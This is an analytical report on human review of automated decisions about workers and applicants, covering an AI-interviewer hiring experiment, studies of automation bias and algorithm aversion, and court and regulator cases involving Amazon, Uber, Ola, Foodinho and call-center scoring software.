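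Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice system and 13,557 by a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered topics such as work experience and willingness to work changing shifts, and both could ask their own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

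| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 | +12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | +17% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse applicants. About 56% of offers made after AI interviews led to a hire who was still employed a month later, compared with 53% after human interviews. A month is a short test, but Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version that hired workers' productivity did not fall.

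One likely reason is that the AI collected more information. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, compared with 7% for the AI. But the AI crashed in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to it.

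When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, perhaps largely because it was available at any hour. Those who picked it had slightly lower test scores, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which weaker applicants do worse when employers use this signal than when employers assign interviewers at random. Offering a human interviewer may therefore hurt some of the applicants who choose the AI.

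The results come from one company, one labor market and one type of job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring research, lists these as limits on how far the results apply elsewhere. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the current technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company.

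### The recruiters kept the hiring decision

The company delegated the interview to AI but left the hiring decision to recruiters, who had the recording, the transcript, the test scores and the authority to say no. Recruiters kept this role in a low-paid setting where very little oversight might be expected, since applicants were numerous and more than 90% of them received no offer. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to any claim that delegation in low-paid work always removes human review.

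The recruiters also treated AI interviews differently from their own. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after a human interview, but by only 4 or 5 points after an AI interview. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test. This looks like caution toward the AI, but recruiters may instead have scored the recordings hastily, which would make those scores less informative. The AI didn't recommend whom to hire, so recruiters had no recommendation to accept without review.

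Keeping people in charge slowed the process. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. Recruiters who have just interviewed someone already know most of what they need, but they have to find time to review a recording. The extra days don't measure how long recruiters spent listening, because a recording may wait in a queue for a week and then be reviewed for two minutes.

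That extra work affects the savings. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs $1.30 at the lowest of three assumed prices. At that price, with a setup cost of $10,000, the AI pays for itself after 8,475 interviews in the low-wage country and 1,972 in the high-wage one. At the highest assumed price, $3.03, it never pays for itself in the low-wage country.

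The company was therefore using AI where recruiters' wages gave it the least reason to, but it had enough applicants to recover the setup cost within months at the lowest price. This fits the earlier argument that the number of similar decisions can matter more than the pay of the person who makes them. The estimates exclude the cost of the recruiter's extra review time. In the low-wage country, an additional $1.18 of review per applicant would cancel the saving.

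AI interviews can also take up more of applicants' time. *Better Together* (2025), another hiring experiment, invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, but only 1,108 completed it. In a related experiment in the same paper, the interview took 30 to 40 minutes. A company that pays a dollar or two per interview can afford to invite everyone, including people it is very unlikely to hire.

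The Philippine results reveal only one kind of hiring mistake, which is hiring someone who soon leaves. That mistake appears in the retention figures, and the company has to recruit again. The data don't show when a recruiter rejects someone who would have done the job well, and the company loses little from such a rejection as long as thousands of others are applying. The experiment shows that AI interviews can help a company fill jobs, but not whether rejected applicants got a fair review or could have had a mistake corrected.

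### Automation bias and its opposite

People who review software's recommendations may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong or inadequate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though following it would give better results. Reviewers can therefore introduce their own mistakes as well as let the software's through.

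*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favored men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

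Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with recommendations from one of the versions. The researchers told those who had the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals in the hiring task earned about 17 euro cents for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved.

The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI's grades favored one applicant by two steps, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the recommendations changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women. The fair version removed this preference, and the generic version turned it into a preference for men. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's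 advice and still pass on its bias, because even a weak influence adds up when it is always in the same direction.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. This is less surprising given the payment scheme, which rewarded professionals for choosing productive applicants but not for being fair. Most of them would have earned more by following either version of the software than they did by making their own choices. In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers who have little reason to correct a bias than about reviewers whose job is to find it.

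People followed AI much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Participants treated white and non-white candidates equally when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the simulated AI favored one group, participants favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

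This result may differ from the European one because participants faced different choices. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the white and non-white candidates were equally qualified. The résumés therefore gave participants little reason to disagree with any single recommendation, and using one to break a tie was not obviously careless. The bias was visible only across several choices, which strengthens the case for checking patterns as well as individual files. But the finding doesn't mean that people would accept 90% of recommendations that a résumé clearly contradicted.

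### Effort, expectations and time

In both hiring experiments, reviewers had to judge which candidate was better. Accuracy is easier to measure when reviewers check a fact against a document. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten tables. Half only had to mark incorrect figures, while the others also had to enter the right ones.

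The extra step made people mark fewer figures as wrong. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy didn't fall. Accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but a fuller statistical model showed no difference.

People can be worse off even when the accuracy of decisions about them doesn't change. Suppose a warehouse supervisor can approve a warning with one click but has to write an explanation to cancel it. If this requirement discourages cancellations, fewer pickers will escape warnings they deserve, and more will be left with warnings they don't. Both mistakes count equally toward overall accuracy, but the first mostly hurts the company and the second mostly hurts the pickers.

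The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than the extra step did. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. In the earlier example, 4% of dismissals were wrong and a review cost $6. If reviewers catch 82% of errors, checking saves the company money when an error costs it more than about $183. If they catch 31%, that threshold rises to about $484. Beck and colleagues' participants had all the information they needed on the screen, but the warehouse's scanner data doesn't show the broken lift.

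Reviewers also check less if they expect to find nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in a simulation with AI models as the reviewers, where 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers knew this rate, they all looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were falsely told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 looked nothing up, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of cases. Across the simulation, reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the error always corrected it.

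AI models may not behave like human supervisors, so this illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how people behave. The mechanism is plausible in a warehouse, where supervisors have less reason to investigate if head office describes its software as 97% accurate.

Better tools can make review faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of AI agents. People using a display that listed each step the agent had taken missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Reviewers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are catching mistakes. Faster review does cost less, so a company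 can afford to check more cases.

The evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on effort. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After accounting for participants' characteristics, they found that people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Careful people may work more slowly, so this doesn't prove that a given reviewer would do better with more time. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which people stuck more closely to an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time. None of these experiments compared reviewers given 20 cases a shift with reviewers given 200, a test that would be closer to the supervisor's problem.

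### Paying reviewers and paying for review

Reviewers' pay may change how hard they work, and it determines how much review a company can buy for a given sum. Experiments have mostly tested the effect on effort.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The offer was worth only 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the £1.95 that everyone received for the task, and many participants may have thought they had no chance of winning. They may also have been trying their best already. In the earlier research that Beck and colleagues review, some studies found that performance pay increases engagement and others found no effect. Higher fixed pay hasn't reliably improved the quality of such work either.

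These experiments don't test whether companies check less when reviewers are expensive. In each, someone had decided beforehand that a person would review the cases. Participants could be careless, but no company could respond to higher reviewer costs by cutting review from every case to one in twenty. The Philippine experiment used a real company, but its recruiters made the decision in all three groups, so the results can't explain why the company left the decision to them. Bad hires may have been costly, its clients may have insisted on human decisions, or it may not yet have trusted the AI.

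Researchers could test whether price is the obstacle by paying for reviewers' time at randomly chosen warehouses and counting how many warnings the managers there choose to have examined. They could also plant false warnings to check whether any additional review is good, although *Counting the Bandages* cautions that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

Researchers have also rarely varied what is at stake for the person affected. Wilson and colleagues came closest. Half of their occupations, such as housekeeper and home health aide, paid $30,000 to $35,000 a year, and half, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, paid $110,000 to $135,000. Biased recommendations swayed participants' choices for both groups of jobs. But the researchers chose the occupations to study racial stereotypes about status, not to test whether reviewers take more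 care over better-paid jobs. The candidates were also fictional, so no real person could miss out on a job because of a careless choice.

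## Case records from warehouses, driving and delivery

Court judgments, regulators' findings and legal letters concern real people who lost a job or an account, whereas the résumé-screening experiments used fictional candidates. Some of these records also include the company's own description of how it made the decision.

### From scanner to dismissal in Baltimore

Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore resembles the hypothetical one with the broken lift. In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon described its dismissal process in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints about violations of workers' right to act collectively. Lecher reported on the letter in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019). The letter and the press coverage describe these steps:

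1. Software tracks each worker's rate. According to Business Insider, it also tracks "time off task", the time a worker spends without scanning anything.
2. When a worker falls short, the system generates a warning "without input from supervisors", in the letter's words as quoted by CBS News.
3. A manager can stop the warning if the worker gives a good explanation, reports KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle.
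4. After several warnings, the system ends the worker's employment.

Amazon's Baltimore site dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Amazon confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees "turned over" for productivity reasons, and said dismissals had generally fallen over the previous two years, both in Baltimore and across North America.

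When the letter became public, Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fires employees. It said supervisors could override the process and that the company coaches people who fall short.

The letter and the denial could both be accurate. If a manager can stop a warning but doesn't have to approve it, the manager is what Baum and Laux call a switch. How well this protects workers depends on how often managers investigate and step in.

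Amazon also had reasons to describe the process differently to different audiences. The letter responded to a complaint to the NLRB. The NLRB's docket for *Amazon, Inc* lists a charge about collective activity in Baltimore, filed in August 2018, and the agency approved its withdrawal nine days after the date of the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter belonging to that case, but the docket doesn't confirm it. In such a dispute, an employer may want to show that no supervisor singled out a troublesome worker, and an automatic process is a good defense. In the press, the same process was embarrassing. So neither statement is strong evidence of how much managers did.

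Basing dismissals on accumulated warnings also carries old mistakes forward. If nobody asked about the lift in March, that warning still counts in June, when the picker may no longer be able to prove the lift was broken. A manager who examines only the latest warning would miss the earlier mistake.

The letter is eight years old, and Amazon may have changed the process since then.

### Scanner data in France

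In France, the dispute was about what data a warehouse may collect. The data-protection regulator, the CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019. In January 2024 it announced a €32 million fine on Amazon France Logistique for what it called an "excessively intrusive" system. The case had taken four years from the first employee complaints and inspections, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), a French government page.

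Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that the CNIL objected to measurements of scanner inactivity and of how fast workers scanned items. Amazon appealed, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024). In December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The trade publication PPC Land describes the three indicators that the court accepted:

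| Indicator | What it records | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between two scans while a worker stores items | It finds likely storage errors and doesn't force anyone to work faster |
| Idle time | More than ten minutes without a scan during certain tasks | It ignores shorter pauses and legally required breaks |
| Latency time | Scanner activity just before and after a break | It covers only a short period |

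The court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had no good reason to keep every quality and productivity indicator for 31 days. Amazon didn't contest several other violations, including a failure to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policies.

This ruling gives little information about oversight, because a lawful measurement can still lead to a warning that nobody examines.

Deleting scanner records quickly can help or hurt a worker who appeals. It stops a manager from searching weeks of old data for a reason to dismiss someone, but a picker who contests a warning after six weeks may need those records to show that everyone in the heavy-goods aisle slowed down on the same two days. A company could reduce this problem by deleting data early, except for the records behind warnings still open to appeal.

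### Targets that workers don't know

A worker who doesn't know the target also has difficulty appealing a warning. California's 2021 Warehouse Quotas law requires employers to tell workers in writing how many tasks they must complete per hour and what discipline they face if they don't. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) announced penalties of $5,901,700 for Amazon warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands.

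California fined Amazon $100 for each of 59,017 violations between October 20, 2023, and March 9, 2024 (Athrappully, 2024). The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers, KQED reports in *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. That is about 20 violations and $2,000 in fines per worker over 20 weeks.

Amazon argued it didn't need a quota system because it used "peer-to-peer evaluation", according to the technology news site 404 Media. A spokesperson said Amazon had no fixed quotas and was appealing. The Labor Commissioner's Office answered that the law covers any speed workers must reach to avoid discipline, whatever the employer calls it.

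Ranking workers against each other affects them differently from setting a fixed target. If the hypothetical warehouse dropped its target of 100 items an hour and instead warned the slowest 5% of its pickers each week, a picker who averaged 90 would not know until the end of the week whether that was enough. With 1,000 pickers, the system would flag 50 people every week, even if everyone had worked faster than the week before. A reviewer could confirm that each of the 50 was in the slowest 5% without considering whether any of them had worked badly.

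The California case is about whether workers were told their quotas, so it can't show whether managers reviewed the warnings. An employer could send warnings automatically or have someone investigate every case, whether or not it disclosed the quotas.

### Four Uber drivers and the reviewers in Krakow

Courts have examined human review more closely in driving than in warehouse work. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes the process as Uber presented it:

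1. Fraud-detection software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to drivers' activity and flagged suspicious cases.
2. Two members of Uber's operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information.
3. Uber told the driver that it had closed the account for fraud. The decision was final, with no possibility of reactivation.

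On paper, this review was more thorough than the warehouse's, because two people were supposed to examine each case. The court still treated three of the four decisions as solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side.

The risk team worked in Krakow, Poland. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), by Worker Info Exchange, the data-rights group that brought the case, quotes the court's complaint that Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and made its decision based on the conversation.

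The remaining driver had received details of the alleged behavior, and Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The appeal court overturned a lower court's ruling on human review, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The appeal court found the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint reports that Uber said it was disappointed the court hadn't recognized its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review".

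The court ruled on what Uber could demonstrate, without watching the reviewers work. The judgment is therefore strong evidence that Uber produced no convincing record of real review, but weaker evidence that nobody examined the cases. A company that reviews carefully should be able to produce notes, records of the time spent on each case and examples of drivers whom reviewers cleared. The judgment also didn't establish whether the three drivers had committed fraud, although Worker Info Exchange calls them innocent.

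An interview can reveal information the software doesn't have. For example, a driver who seems to have taken a detour may have been avoiding a closed road. An interview is also easier for a court to verify than a reviewer's state of mind. But if companies learn that a phone call satisfies judges, they may make short scripted calls that never change the outcome.

The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. Uber had to describe the factors it considered and their weighting at an aggregate level, so that the drivers could understand the decisions and challenge them. Uber had argued that details of its anti-fraud systems were trade secrets and that disclosure would help people evade the systems. That concern is reasonable for exact thresholds, because a dishonest driver could stay just below them, but the court didn't require Uber to disclose those.

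Six months later, a lower court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the cases of two drivers. Uber had sent more information about the human review but not about the software's logic. By then it owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the ADCU, the British drivers' union that supported the case.

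The court process was slow for these drivers. Uber emailed one of them in August 2020, warning that it might notify the police, and the appeal ruling came two years and eight months later.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other kinds of deactivation between 2018 and 2022. It found that software temporarily closed accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that cooperated in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". In the Amsterdam case, by contrast, Uber had reviewers but couldn't show that they did much.

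Uber disputes part of the finding. As Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, states that Uber has stopped the violations and that its appeal is pending.

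Uber's systems were looking for drivers who took detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. One argument for suspending drivers before a review is that this behavior could otherwise keep harming passengers while the case waits. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at the decisions first.

How much a driver loses from a mistaken suspension depends largely on how long the driver waits for a review. Suppose a driver who earns €120 a day is suspended by mistake, and a proper ten-minute review costs the platform €6. The driver loses perhaps €15 if someone reviews the case within an hour and €360 if it waits three days, but the review costs the platform the same either way. Hiring enough reviewers to keep the queue short costs more, particularly if many cases arrive at once, so the platform saves money at the driver's expense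 when it lets the queue grow. The length of suspensions would therefore be a useful measure of oversight, even for platforms that eventually review every case.

The size of the fine had little to do with what each driver lost. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that European regulators can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover, and this fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. Under the earlier rule for when a company gains from checking, a legal award for each mistake makes that mistake more worth catching. A fine based on turnover instead gives the company a strong reason to avoid an unlawful process but little reason to catch one more error within a lawful one.

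The finding could also change on appeal. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies.

### Pay and job offers

Unlike deactivated drivers, those who get fewer or worse trips may never notice, because no one tells them. On the same day as its Uber ruling, the Amsterdam court ruled on Ola Cabs, a ride-hailing company based in India that operated in Britain. Ola used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings in automated decisions about who got which trips. According to Worker Info Exchange, the court ordered Ola to give three drivers meaningful information about both. WageIndicator says the information had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand or challenge the decisions.

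In an earlier Ola case in March 2021, a lower court found that workers were subject to automated decision-making, which gave them a right to demand human intervention. The drivers' lawyer, quoted by the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), said this was, to their knowledge, the first such finding. In the later case, Ola argued that the drivers and the groups supporting them were abusing data-protection rights, but the appeal court rejected this argument.

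The Amsterdam court treated Uber's pricing in a similar way. Each fare is a small decision, but the court noted that successive fares together determine a driver's income. These are low-visibility decisions in the sense Goldstein used for police work. Reviewing each one would hardly be practical. If a platform arranged 100,000 trips a day, looking at each price for ten seconds would take 278 hours of work a day. Checking for patterns across many trips makes more sense, but a driver can't do that with only their own trips.

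Drivers can request their records and pool them. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a 2026 class action against Uber, uses data obtained this way. The foundation alleges that Uber's software sets pay and assigns trips without human involvement. Its economic consultants estimated that the software reduced hourly earnings for 48% of drivers in the Dutch data, by an average of €7,508 a year, and for 66.7% in the British data, by an average of £5,337.

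These are a claimant's preliminary estimates, and the drivers whose data it obtained may differ from other drivers. The Dutch figure also implies that about half the drivers did not lose. Even so, this kind of analysis could detect harm that neither the drivers nor a reviewer checking one fare at a time would see.

In 2021, Italy's data-protection regulator fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian food-delivery subsidiary, €2.6 million over similar software. The company scored its couriers automatically and could exclude them from work based on their scores. The regulator found that couriers had no adequate way to get a person to intervene or to contest the result. Foodinho challenged the fine in court.

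The regulator fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, after an investigation prompted by the death of a courier in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence. Foodinho had sent the dead courier an automatic message saying it had deactivated the account for a breach of its terms. We can't tell from one message how often such mistakes happen, but probably no one who knew about the accident read it before it went out.

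### Cameras in delivery vans

In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers told the news site Motherboard that AI cameras in their vans had penalized them when another car cut in front of them or when they glanced at a side mirror. The penalties lowered their safety scores and could cost them bonuses. Amazon said the cameras had reduced accidents.

A camera that warns drivers when they follow too closely may prevent crashes even if it sometimes blames the wrong driver. Using the same alerts to calculate pay is a harder problem, because a mistake then costs the driver money instead of causing a minor annoyance. A company could keep the immediate warnings and have a person watch the clip before an event affects anyone's bonus.

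Seeking recourse is also more complicated for these van drivers than for warehouse workers, because the drivers work for Amazon's contractors. A driver may have to persuade the contractor to dispute a score from Amazon's system. If the contractor's payments from Amazon also depend on these scores, the contractor has a reason to challenge mistakes, but it may find it easier to replace a low-scoring driver.

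### What reinstatements reveal about errors

When a platform reopens an account after an appeal, this suggests that the original decision was wrong. It would be tempting to use the share of successful appeals as an error rate, but that share depends heavily on who appeals and how carefully anyone looks. In this invented example, two platforms make exactly the same number of mistakes:

| | Easy appeals, careful review | Hard appeals, nominal review |
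|---|---|---|
| Deactivations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful deactivations | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals from wrongly deactivated drivers | 60 | 20 |
| Appeals from other drivers | 40 | 20 |
| Accounts reopened, all wrongly deactivated | 50 | 2 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 5% |

The true error rate is 10% on both platforms, but 50% of appeals succeed on the careful platform and only 5% on the careless one. Anyone comparing the platforms by successful appeals would conclude that the careless one had the better software.

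Many people with good grounds to appeal may never do so. Nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to research by the Dutch authority reported by PPC Land. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 95 ride-hailing, shopping and food-delivery workers in Texas and 12 other US states, and concluded that a lack of information makes it extremely difficult for workers to challenge decisions about their work or pay. JURIST's *Human rights group says major US digital labor platforms misclassifying gig workers* adds that workers feared being fired by an app without explanation.

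Low pay can discourage appeals. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023 and calculated a median wage of $5.12 an hour after subtracting work-related expenses and the value of missing employee benefits. At that rate, a mistaken suspension that lasts for a 40-hour week costs a worker about $205, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The survey didn't use a random sample, so its figures describe only the workers who responded.

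Some reinstatements have little to do with whether the original decision was correct. In April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reopen several drivers' accounts within a week, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court ruled by default because Uber offered no defense, so the judgment doesn't establish that Uber was wrong about the drivers' conduct. A platform may also reopen an account because it is short of drivers, or because a union or journalist has asked about it.

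Independently re-examining a random sample of deactivations, including those nobody appealed, would give a better estimate. In the invented example, the error rate would come out at about 10% on both platforms.

### How common this is, and whether cost explains it

The cases above come from workers who knew something was wrong and found an organization to help them. The investigation that led to Uber's 2026 fine began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights group. A driver who moved to another app after a suspension without complaining would not appear in these records. But companies that review decisions carefully give people less reason to sue, so these cases may make the industry look worse than it is.

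Differences in law also affect which cases become public. The GDPR gives European drivers and regulators grounds to challenge a decision simply because no person was involved, and much of the detail about Uber and Ola comes from such challenges. In the OECD survey, American managers were far more likely than European ones to report software that sanctions workers, yet the Baltimore process came to light through a dispute about something else. The number of public cases in a country is therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is there. JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch has since documented platform work in nine countries, but more interviews with affected workers can't supply the missing total either.

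James Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, argues that platforms automated these decisions "to save money" and avoid their responsibilities as employers, but this is a claimant's opinion. Under the GDPR, a solely automated decision can be unlawful whatever the company's reason for automating it, so neither the Amsterdam court nor the Dutch authority had to find out why Uber used so little human review. An internal estimate of what reviewers would cost, followed by a decision not to hire them, would be much stronger evidence that a platform automated to save money.

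The known numbers suggest that reviewers' pay alone does little to explain the lack of review in the most serious cases. If Uber closed 126 European accounts for low ratings in 2021, one person working full time could have spent an hour on each in a little over three weeks. The 300 dismissals in Baltimore amount to five or six a week. An hour of a supervisor's time on each would have cost about $225 a week, at the $42 an hour used in the earlier warehouse example.

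These sums are so small that they probably don't explain any failure to examine the cases properly. More likely explanations are that the companies thought their software was accurate, or that a wrongful decision would cost them little. Cost is a more plausible obstacle to reviewing warnings, brief suspensions and fares, because there are so many more of them.

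## Call centers: workers scored by software and callers answered by it

Call centers automate decisions about both workers and callers. Software scores the workers' calls, and a worker can lose a bonus or a job over a wrong score. Bots answer some of the callers, who can miss out on a refund if the answer is wrong. Callers can often switch to another company, so companies have a reason to care about their bots' mistakes.

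### From a few calls to every call

A supervisor has time to listen to only a few of each call-center worker's calls, but software can score all of them. Ameenah Salaam, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, describes products that purportedly measure tone of voice, speaking pace and how closely a worker follows the script. The products advise the worker during the call and flag problems to managers on a live dashboard. Salaam is an officer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents many call-center workers.

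Suppose each worker takes 1,200 calls a month. A good worker mishandles 2% of them and a weak one 10%.

| | Supervisor hears 5 calls | Software scores all 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker | 10% chance of hearing a mistake | 24 mistakes on file |
| Weak worker | 41% chance of hearing a mistake | 120 mistakes on file |

With five calls, luck matters a great deal. In most months the supervisor hears nothing wrong from the weak worker, and occasionally the supervisor catches the good worker on a bad call. Scoring every call distinguishes the two much better if the company compares their error rates, but it also leaves the good worker with 24 documented mistakes.

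Sean O'Brady, who studies call centers at McMaster University, explains why that matters in an interview with Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*. Employers with a union contract need just cause to dismiss someone. A union could once answer a bad call by pointing to a year of good statistics. Now an employer who wants to get rid of a worker, perhaps for complaining about conditions, can search AI transcripts for every error. O'Brady says arbitrators often don't see such a dismissal as targeted. A reviewer would have to compare the worker's record with those of colleagues who kept their jobs. Listening to the 24 calls again wouldn't help this worker, because the mistakes are real.

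The software can also be wrong. Salaam reports complaints that it doesn't recognize certain pronunciations and is biased against workers of color when it judges empathy. These are workers' complaints passed on by their union, so they don't show how common the problem is. Scoring more calls evens out random errors, but it can't correct this kind of bias. If the software wrongly marked down 5% of calls for every worker with a particular accent, each would get about 60 unfair marks a month.

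In a survey for Doellgast and O'Brady (2020), *Making call center jobs better*, 80% of workers reported frequent system crashes or malfunctions. When a frozen screen makes a call run long, it can make the worker look slow. Long calls can also hurt a score without a malfunction. A worker at the British telecoms company BT told Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, that starting a break a minute or two late lowers "adherence", a measure of how closely someone keeps to the schedule, even when a customer is still on the line.

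A disputed call should be easier to check than a picker's warning because there is often a recording, but listening takes time. If each call lasts six minutes, reviewing the good worker's 24 flagged calls takes 2.4 hours, or about $100 of a supervisor's time at $42 an hour. For a team of 15 such workers, the reviews would take 36 hours a month, compared with 7.5 hours for the old five-call samples, so checking the software's results properly would require far more listening than the software saves.

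### Coaching and punishment

Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes call-center workers in India whose software coached them during calls and predicted how customers would rate them. Some employers used the results only for coaching, while others fed them directly into performance evaluations. Employers also differed on whether workers had to follow nearly every prompt or could use their own judgment. Workers under both policies had seen the software give wrong recommendations, and those who could ignore them felt more in control of the service they gave.

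AI can help when it makes suggestions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied software that proposed replies to customer-support workers, who could use or ignore them. It raised hourly productivity by an average of 14%, Fortune reports. The result is not evidence for automated scoring, because the software was helping workers answer customers.

According to Salaam, a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA members, conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities, found that tools for finding information and for training improved job satisfaction. But most respondents said that automated feedback worsened their stress, and most said it didn't make their work fairer or improve customer service.

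Employers commonly used monitoring data to punish workers before generative AI. Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed 2,100 CWA members in December 2017, and 70% felt their employer used the data mainly for discipline. About 30% agreed it helped them develop their skills. Over 70% considered their performance targets unreasonable, and 77% reported high or very high personal stress. Stress was greatest among workers who reported heavy electronic monitoring, frequent formal discipline, unreasonable targets and unfair pay.

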